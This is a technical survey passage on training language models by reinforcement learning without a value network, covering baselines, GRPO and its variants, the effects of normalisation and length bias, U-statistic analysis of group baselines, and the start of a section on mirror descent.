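# Policy optimisation without a value function in reinforcement learning for language models

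## Policies, rewards and the job of a value function

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own attempts, whereas supervised learning trains it on examples of correct output. For a large language model, this stage comes after pretraining on text. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or another network scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use the method to make models follow instructions and to improve them at mathematics and programming. Early pipelines mostly relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains the language model alongside a second network, called a value function or critic, that predicts how well an answer will score. Many newer methods drop the value function. Some compare several answers to the same prompt with each other, while others fit the model's log probabilities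 directly to the rewards.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The reward r(x, y) is a single number for a finished answer y to a prompt x. In mathematics a program can compare the final result with the known solution, and for code it can run tests, so the reward is often 1 or 0. Helpfulness and tone can't be checked this way, so developers train a reward model. In the usual method, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to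 give the preferred answer the higher score. The network's weights then stay frozen while the policy trains. With either kind of reward, the goal is to maximise the expected reward J(π), the average of r(x, y) over the training prompts and the answers π generates for them.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

To raise J(π), the optimiser needs its gradient with respect to the model's weights. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over all possible answers, and only π depends on the weights. The gradient is therefore the sum of r(x, y) ∇π(y|x). Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But ∇π equals π ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself writes:

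∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

This is the policy gradient. In practice one estimates it by sampling some answers, computing for each the direction in weight space that makes it more probable, multiplying that direction by the answer's reward, and averaging the results. Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to replace the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y) − b(x), where the baseline b(x) may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. This leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged. The subtracted term averages to b(x) times the mean of ∇log π(y|x), and that mean equals the sum of ∇π(y|x) over all answers. Because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, the sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

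A toy policy shows how a baseline can remove noise from the gradient estimate. The policy has two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and a single weight θ that sets the probability of the right answer to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At p = 0.5, the true gradient is 0.25, but the estimate from one sampled answer is 0.5 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the estimate exactly 0.25 for either answer.

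A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance, though. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, write the variance as a quadratic function of b. It is lowest when b is the average reward, with each answer weighted by the squared length of its gradient ∇log π(y|x). According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), any other baseline raises the variance by exactly the mean squared gradient length times the squared distance from the best baseline. In the toy policy at p = 0.8, the best baseline is 0.2, while the mean reward is 0.8. Subtracting the mean reward there makes the variance nine times as large as subtracting nothing.

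The mean reward is nevertheless the usual choice. It equals the best baseline whenever the squared gradient length is uncorrelated with the reward. It is also easy to interpret, because subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than this policy usually does on this prompt. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

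### What the critic does in PPO

An answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the estimator above crudely gives all of them the same credit. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how each reasoning step changed a model's chance of solving problems from the MATH dataset and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

PPO treats each token as a separate action. The state sₖ is the prompt plus all the tokens before token k, and the reward arrives only after the last token. The value V(sₖ) is the expected reward if the policy continues from that state. The critic is a network that estimates this value, typically a copy of the language model (or of the reward model) with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. It trains alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that follow.

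Credit for a token then comes from the change in the forecast. Call it δₖ = V(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ), with the actual reward standing in for V(sₖ₊₁) after the final token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who were training simulated robots to walk, combined these changes into one estimate of the advantage. Without discounting of later rewards, which is the usual setting for language models, it is

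Aₖ = δₖ + λδₖ₊₁ + λ²δₖ₊₂ + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Take an answer of three steps that turns out correct and earns a reward of 1. Suppose the critic's forecast is 0.5 after the prompt, 0.5 after the first step and 0.9 after the second.

| Step | Forecast before | Forecast or reward after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
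| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 (reward) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0 the second step gets most of the credit and the first gets none, which is correct if the forecasts are right. At λ = 1 the sum equals the actual reward minus the forecast at that point, so the critic serves only as a baseline and its errors cannot shift the average gradient. Each token's credit is noisier, though, because it depends on chance in everything that came after it.

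For any λ below 1, the critic's forecast partly replaces the reward, and a wrong forecast biases the gradient. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise, because a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy however many samples one draws, while noise averages out with more samples. The problem is worse for longer answers. With λ = 0.95, the actual reward has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻²³ at the first token of a 1,000-token answer, so practically all the credit there comes from the critic. One fix is to increase λ with length. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use λ = 1 − 1/(αH) for an answer of H tokens. With α = 0.5, this keeps the weight of the actual reward at the first token near 0.14, however long the answer.

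How much noise there is to remove is an empirical question. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1 to 0. They suggest that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random weights. The experiment covered only chat preferences, so the result may not hold for long reasoning or for agents. Wei and colleagues found that a critic's usefulness depends on the batch size and the task.

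### What the critic costs

The first drawback of a critic is its memory use. PPO with a reward model can require four models at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the original for reference, the reward model and the critic. The critic is itself a large language model, and because it is trained, it also needs optimiser memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put its weights and optimiser together at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, which doubles the GPU memory needed for training. The critic also adds a forward pass for every prediction and a forward and backward pass for every update.

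The second drawback is prediction error. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured it by taking reasoning steps written by DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, having the policy finish the answer 256 times from each step, and treating the share of correct endings as the true value. The critic's predictions were poor at first, and by the end of training about 65% of them were within 0.05 of the true value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, where the text differs most from its training data.

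Oddly, the same critics looked healthy on the standard test. They accounted for 70 to 90% of the variance in the returns. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings: a PPO critic learns to tell good answers from bad ones, yet its forecast stays nearly flat within each answer, even where the true value jumps. They name this value flattening. Part of the cause is that, at λ = 1 for the critic's targets, every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. For forecasts v₁ to v_T with mean m, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

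average of (vₖ − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (vₖ − m)²

The second part is a penalty on any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the squared error would still be smallest at the true values, so the penalty explains why learning is slow and incomplete but doesn't make the objective wrong. The other cause they identify is redundancy between neighbouring states, which differ by a single token, so thousands of nearly identical updates pull their forecasts together.

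Similarly, *SPPO* (2026) plots critic forecasts for ten randomly chosen mathematics problems, and the curves for right and wrong answers overlap until the last few tokens. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports a more severe failure. When the critic started as a copy of the reward model, which is common practice, long-reasoning runs got worse from the start and the answers became much shorter. A reward model is trained to score complete answers, so its scores for partial answers are biased.

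### A whole answer as one action

Since the reward arrives only at the end, one can treat the entire answer as a single action, with the prompt as the state, instead of treating each token as an action. Ahmadian and colleagues argue for this approach, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, that many implementations already use it. Theorists call this setup a contextual bandit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both build their results on it.

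Treating the whole response as a single action makes the mathematics much shorter. Nothing happens after the action, so its value is its reward, r(x, y). The value of the state, V(x), is the policy's expected reward on prompt x, and the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x). There are no intermediate states whose values need estimating. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, because log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. But every token receives the same advantage, so the method can't single out the decisive step.

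The simplification suits a model that reads a problem and writes one answer, but it fails when the model works over many turns or calls tools. Suppose a model sends a search query, reads the result and then writes its reply. The policy did not write the search result, and the same query may lead to success on one run and failure on the next. The value of sending the query is then an average over what the tool may return and what the model does afterwards, and no single reward equals it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) therefore models such tasks turn by turn, with random replies from the environment. Assigning credit also gets harder because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, a reward at the end does not identify which turns made success more or less likely.

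The policy gradient still applies to an entire interaction. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient as long as the training code leaves the tool's text out of the loss. Shen and colleagues describe this masking as the standard remedy. But theorems that equate an action's value with its reward do not carry over unchanged.

### What "without a value function" means

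A method works without a value function if it trains no network to predict the reward from a prompt or a partial answer. A reward model is not a value function, because it assigns the reward to a finished answer, and that reward is what a value function would predict.

A method without a value network can still estimate V(x). The average reward of G answers sampled from the policy for a prompt is an unbiased estimate. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, 16 answers give a standard error of 0.125. Ahmadian and colleagues liken an average of this kind to a "parameter-free value-function", and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the best-known method to take its baseline from one. VinePPO, the algorithm of Kazemnejad and colleagues, also estimates values partway through an answer. It feeds a partial answer back to the policy, samples nine continuations by default and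 averages their rewards. This gives a value for every reasoning step without a value function in the sense used here, but it requires generating more text instead of using memory for a value network.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Generating answers is slow, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the answers come from a policy that is slightly out of date. The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the probability of a token or an answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If a token had probability 0.20 at sampling and has 0.25 now, its ratio is 1.25, so it counts for a quarter more in the average. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios and can grow quickly. If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, its ratio is about 7.3. Extreme ratios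 make the estimate unstable, so *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping, which removes the incentive to push a ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a current policy π and a reference policy π_ref, KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers y drawn from π for a prompt x. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers probability 0.5, and the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero only if the two policies agree. It is not symmetric, and swapping the policies in this example gives about 0.22.

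Many training objectives subtract a multiple of this divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref)

The smaller η is, the closer the policy stays to the reference. Ahmadian and colleagues note that optimising against a learned reward model without the penalty makes the text less coherent. The reference policy may be the original model, fixed throughout training, or a recent version of the policy that the trainer replaces as training proceeds.

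## Baselines taken from other sampled answers

The simplest way to train a language model without a critic is REINFORCE with one sampled answer per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a moving average as the baseline:

A = r(x, y) − b, where b is the average of all rewards so far in training

This baseline takes almost no computation, and it leaves the mean of the gradient estimate unchanged because past rewards don't depend on the new answer. But it is the same for every prompt. If b is 0.5, the average advantage is 0.4 on a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, so most updates raise the probability of the sampled answer. On a problem that it solves 10% of the time, most updates lower that probability. These effects cancel out over many samples, but they add noise to every batch.

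### Comparing answers to the same prompt

If the policy writes several answers to each prompt, every prompt can have its own baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the average of the other G − 1 rewards

Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed this estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models. Its baseline for each answer leaves out that answer's own reward, because a baseline that depends on the sampled answer can bias the gradient.

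If one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is 1, because the other seven rewards average 0. Each wrong answer's advantage is −1/7, because the other seven rewards average 1/7.

Subtracting the mean of all eight rewards looks like a cruder method, since each answer's own reward is then part of its baseline. The mean is 1/8, and the advantages become 0.875 and −0.125. But the two methods differ only by a constant. The sum of all the rewards is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the mean is that sum divided by G, and

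rᵢ − mean(r) = ((G − 1)/G) (rᵢ − bᵢ)

The leave-one-out advantages are exactly G/(G − 1) times the mean-centred ones, or 8/7 times when G = 8. A slightly larger learning rate with the mean-centred advantages makes up for the difference.

In the 2024 experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a trained Pythia-6.9B model's summaries with reference summaries. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries in 77.9% of comparisons when it was trained using RLOO with four answers per prompt, and in 70.7% when it was trained using REINFORCE with the moving average. On dialogue data, however, the same base model had a lower RLOO win rate with four answers per prompt (43.7%) than with two (47.6%).

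### GRPO

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It subtracts the mean of the group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of answer i gets this advantage. In the example, the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331.

| Method | Advantage of answer i | The correct answer | Each wrong answer |
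|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | rᵢ − mean of the others | 1 | −0.143 |
| Mean-centring | rᵢ − mean(r) | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| GRPO | (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The last row uses the standard deviation that divides by G. Dividing by G − 1 instead would give 2.47 and −0.35. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on this convention as well as on the group size and the variety of rewards. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

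The DeepSeek team dropped the critic to save memory and computation, and gave two other reasons. A reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Reward models also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so it makes sense to use their scores to compare such answers. The rest of GRPO follows PPO, including the clipped importance ratio, except that the KL penalty is added directly to the loss instead of to the reward.

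The team trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 answers to each, and the model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH. DeepSeek then used GRPO at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), post-training for R1 took only about 147,000 hours on H800 GPUs, and R1's success made GRPO popular. GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often uses far more answers per prompt than PPO.

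In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to two divisions in GRPO. The first is by the standard deviation. The second is by the answer's length, and is implicit in averaging the loss over each answer's tokens. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both. Its advantage is rᵢ − mean(r), so it is RLOO with PPO's clipping and a slightly different learning rate.

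### How the division reweights prompts

For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what dividing by the standard deviation does. Write sᵢ for ∇log π(yᵢ|x), the direction in weight space that makes answer i more probable. Let s₊ be the average of these directions over the correct answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. If k of the G answers are correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the update for the prompt is

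(1/G) Σ Aᵢ sᵢ = σ (s₊ − s₋)

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its multiplier is σ² instead of σ. With one correct answer in eight, GRPO multiplies the difference s₊ − s₋ by 0.331 and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by 0.109. With four correct answers, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25. The group with one correct answer therefore gets 66% of the weight of the group with four under GRPO, but 44% under Dr. GRPO.

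GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows the gap between even and lopsided groups, but the multiplier for the whole prompt is still largest for an even split. This contradicts a common description of GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that a 7–1 split inflates the advantages, so that almost decided prompts count the most. The odd answer out does get an advantage of 2.65 in size, compared with 1 for each answer in an evenly split group, but the other seven get only 0.38 each.

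With very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability that the policy solves a prompt. This is because GRPO divides the gradient of p by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the GRPO objective by 0.020, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 increases it by 0.044. Either change increases Dr. GRPO's objective by 0.01. Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias.

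Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, each with a success rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% account for 24.7% of the gradient weight with the division and 13.9% without it. The effect is weaker in small groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

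Bay and Yearick present GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO (ByteDance's 2025 variant of GRPO) as three settings of one dial. The algebra holds for any policy if rewards are 0 or 1, the answers come from the current policy, and clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length are ignored. The dial fits GRPO, which weights groups by σ, and Dr. GRPO, which weights them by σ². It fits DAPO less well, because DAPO uses the same weights as GRPO. DAPO differs in discarding groups in which σ is zero, which contribute nothing under any of the three methods, and sampling other prompts to replace them.

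### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way of choosing step sizes. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. For a log-linear policy (a softmax over fixed features of each answer), they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps for low-variance prompts, where this bound allows longer steps.

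They then bound how far training can be from a point where the gradient is zero. The division changes this bound by a factor of 2.5 times the reward's standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps. It therefore gives a better bound if this average is below 0.4, the reward's standard deviation on a problem that the policy solves 20% or 80% of the time. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47.

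The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer to each question, and prompts whose features are orthogonal, so that learning from one prompt doesn't disturb the others. On GSM8K, the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but not at the end. Ge and colleagues therefore add a variant, IS-GRPO, whose guarantee doesn't need orthogonality. It picks each question with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of the plain expected reward. IS-GRPO thus keeps the adaptive step size but gives up the extra weight on easy and hard prompts.

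Division helped under some conditions in experiments. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with and without it. After 300 iterations, the version with division was about 3 percentage points ahead on the easier training problems and 7 points ahead on the harder ones, but the gap then narrowed. The methods ranked in the same order when a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder MATH problems. When that model trained on problems it had already largely solved, the final differences between methods were within the variation between random seeds. The step-size argument predicts this, because division can only help if the prompts that still produce a gradient differ in variance.

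Other tests are less favourable to Dr. GRPO or harder to interpret. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two seeds, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, so its average lead was smaller than the difference between the seeds. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. But each simulated prompt had its own single weight, so prompts could not interfere with each other. Some of GRPO's lead may also come from faster learning, because σ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every step if the learning rate stays the same.

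The theory and experiments suggest that division helps most in the middle of training, when the batch mixes problems of very different difficulty. However, GRPO with division no longer follows the gradient of the average success rate, so anyone who cares about that average has a reason to leave division out.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the policy, whichever of these methods one uses. (GRPO's formula gives 0/0, which the small constant in the denominator turns into 0.) For a prompt with success probability p, the chance of such a group is

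pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers is all correct or all wrong is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Using the Big-Math success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted in this way, and 17% of groups of 64. On 11.2% of the problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in either all or none of its 64 attempts, so the calculation counts every group on those problems as wasted, whatever its size. The share of wasted groups also grows during training, as the policy learns to solve more of the problems on every attempt.

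When all the sampled answers to a problem get the same reward, a baseline averaged from those rewards gives every answer an advantage of zero. Suppose a policy solves a problem 90% of the time and gets all eight sampled answers right, earning a reward of 1 for each. A baseline equal to the true expected reward, 0.9, would give each answer an advantage of 0.1, but the group mean and the leave-one-out mean are both 1, so each advantage is 0. The leave-one-out gradient estimate is still unbiased because groups with mixed rewards compensate on average, but when most groups in a batch have identical rewards, the policy has few groups to learn from.

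DAPO's remedy is to keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this raised the success rate on the hardest prompts fastest, but it required 3.5 times as much sampling. Another remedy is to compare rewards with a fixed constant instead of the group mean, so that even a unanimous group moves the policy.

### The length bias

The policy gradient adds up the contributions of all the tokens in an answer, each weighted by the full advantage. GRPO divides that sum by the number of tokens. In the example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, so each token gets −0.0038 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.00038 if it has 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, and the policy drifts towards them. For correct answers the effect is reversed, because short ones gain the most per token.

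Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because all sequences have the same length.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH questions with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, while accuracy held up. The loss function may therefore also explain some of the steady growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Many people took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason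 at length.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. The effect seems to depend on the model, though. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), training with division by length was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length and whose wrong answers tended to be longer. It was stable on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose answers varied less. *RL in Name Only* (2025) also attributes much of the growth in length to wrong answers, because a fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than when it learned from correct answers only.

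### REINFORCE++ and normalising over the batch

One can also keep a division but compute the standard deviation over the whole batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose two methods of this kind. The basic one needs only a single answer per prompt. It subtracts a KL penalty from each reward, which gives a raw advantage A, and then normalises over the batch:

A′ = (A − mean of A over the batch) / (standard deviation of A over the batch)

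REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over the whole batch, so its baseline is one number for all prompts, as in REINFORCE with a moving average. REINFORCE++ with baseline first subtracts the group mean from each reward, then normalises the results over the batch.

Suppose a batch contains two groups of eight answers, one with a single correct answer and the other with four. After subtracting each group's mean, the standard deviation over all 16 values is 0.424. The correct answer in the first group gets an advantage of 0.875/0.424, or 2.06, and each correct answer in the second gets 0.5/0.424, or 1.18. Both groups have the same divisor, so their relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO. The only difference is that the step size depends on the batch and grows as more groups become unanimous.

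Hu and colleagues criticise GRPO's normalisation within each group on three grounds. The first is that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the advantage. An unusually good answer raises its group's standard deviation, which shrinks its own advantage, and no fixed learning rate can correct for this. They prove the bias for normally distributed rewards. If the standard deviation is computed over a batch of 1,024 answers instead, a single answer barely affects it, so the bias almost disappears.

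The second objection, that the advantage explodes when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, is wrong if taken literally. In a group of G answers, a reward can never lie more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.65 for eight answers. The real problem is that if a reward model gives eight answers almost the same score, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences until they count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

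The paper's third objection is that GRPO overfits to particular prompts, because an answer only has to score higher than the others in its group, not be good by any wider standard. But this comparison within the group comes from subtracting the group mean, which REINFORCE++ with baseline also does.

In Hu and colleagues' chat experiments with Llama-3-8B, REINFORCE++ with one answer per prompt scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult requests, and GRPO with four answers per prompt scored 46.8. For mathematics with a Python tool, the version of REINFORCE++ with a baseline averaged 24.1% over five competition benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 22.6%. Most of that lead came from one benchmark, AIME 2025, and the two runs also used different formulas for the KL penalty, so the gain may not be due to the difference in normalisation. To test for overfitting, they also trained models on just 30 problems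 from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%.

These results conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that, at 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's. Hu and colleagues cite a much larger study, ScaleRL, which found normalisation over the batch slightly better. The difference is probably small in most settings.

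### GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic

Zhou and colleagues ask how good the group mean is as a substitute for a perfect critic. Their analysis rests on the fact that the leave-one-out gradient is a U-statistic, which means an average of a symmetric function over all pairs in a sample. (The ordinary sample variance is another example: it is the average over all pairs of half their squared difference.) Here the function is

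h(i, j) = ½ (sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Each pair of answers moves the policy towards the one with the higher reward, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. The group of eight with one correct answer has 28 pairs, of which 21 are ties. The other seven each contribute half the difference between the correct answer's direction and a wrong answer's. The average over all 28 pairs is 0.125 (s₊ − s₋), which is also the result of using the leave-one-out advantages of 1 and −1/7.

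Statisticians have studied U-statistics since the 1940s, and a standard decomposition splits this one into three uncorrelated parts. The first is the true gradient. The second is the error that one would make with the true value V(x) as the baseline, that is, with a perfect critic. The third is an extra error from having to estimate V(x) from the group. For a single prompt, the mean squared error is therefore

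(error constant with a perfect critic)/G + a term of order 1/G²

As G grows, the last term becomes negligible, and the group mean does as well as a perfect critic. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with Qwen2.5 models of half a billion parameters. With eight answers per question, the error was already close to the error with the true value as the baseline, and with 32 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

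Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller mean squared error. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, which is harmless, and that the squared length of sᵢ is uncorrelated with the reward on each prompt. This second assumption is what makes the mean reward the best baseline, and it fails, for example, in the toy policy with two answers at p = 0.8. They support it indirectly, by pointing to the success of PPO and similar methods. The comparison also leaves out baselines that change from token to token, such as the forecasts of PPO's critic.

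A further result extends the optimality from the gradient to the trained policy. For large groups, the policy's expected reward ends up as close to the best possible as it would with a perfect critic. This result needs stronger assumptions about the shape of the objective, including that the gradient can be small only if the policy is already nearly optimal. The toy policy violates this assumption because its gradient vanishes as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, where the policy is worst.

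All these optimality results concern the leave-one-out form, without division by the standard deviation, clipping or a KL penalty. A supplement extends the U-statistic form and the error analysis to GRPO with these features. But GRPO with division by the standard deviation estimates the gradient of a different objective, so the optimality results fit RLOO and Dr. GRPO better than GRPO, the method they are named after.

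The same analysis gives a rule for the group size. Suppose that each step has a budget of N answers, divided among B prompts with G answers each. The squared error of the gradient then has the form

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

where c₁ measures how much the gradient varies from prompt to prompt, c₂ is the noise that would remain with a perfect critic, and c₃ comes from estimating the baseline. Replacing B with N/G turns this into (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/N. Larger groups improve the baseline but leave room for fewer prompts, and the best compromise is G = √(c₃/c₁). The budget N does not appear in this formula, and neither does the number of training steps, so one could find the best group size in a small experiment and keep it for a large one.

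Evidence on the best group size is still limited. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,024 answers per step, groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at almost every checkpoint, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per setting, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 answers and 128 for a budget of 4,096. All 18 settings on MATH scored between 74.9% and 78.2%, so the choice of group size made little difference there.

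A single group size is also a compromise between prompts of different difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate how many answers GRPO needs for its average update to reach 95% of the large-group value. It needs 11 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 69 for one that it solves 5% of the time.

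## Mirror descent in policy space and in dual space

The methods in the previous section change the policy by taking gradient steps on the model's weights. A gradient step with learning rate λ goes to the weights θ that maximise

⟨∇J, θ − θ_t⟩ − ‖θ − θ_t‖²/(2λ)

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The first term is the predicted gain in reward, and the second is a penalty for moving the weights. But distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between policies. As Neumann, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Utility of Mirror Descent in Off-policy Actor-Critic*, point out, a small change in the weights can change the policy a lot, and a large one can hardly change it at all. In the toy policy with a single weight, moving the weight from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 73%, while moving it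 from 5 to 6 raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. Mirror descent penalises the change in the policy instead.

### Mirror maps and Bregman divergences

For a single prompt, a policy π is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. A mirror map Φ is a strictly convex function of that list. Its gradient ∇Φ(π) is a list of the same length, whose entries are the policy's dual coordinates.

The mirror map also supplies a measure of distance, the Bregman divergence. To get it, draw the tangent to Φ at a policy π′ and measure how far Φ lies above that tangent at another policy π:

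D(π, π′) = Φ(π) − Φ(π′) − ⟨∇Φ(π′), π − π′⟩

Because Φ is strictly convex, the divergence is positive unless the two policies are equal.

| Mirror map | Φ(π) | Dual coordinate of answer y | Bregman divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | ½ Σ π(y)² | π(y) | ½ Σ (π(y) − π′(y))² |
| Negative entropy | Σ π(y) log π(y) | log π(y) + 1 | KL(π‖π′) |

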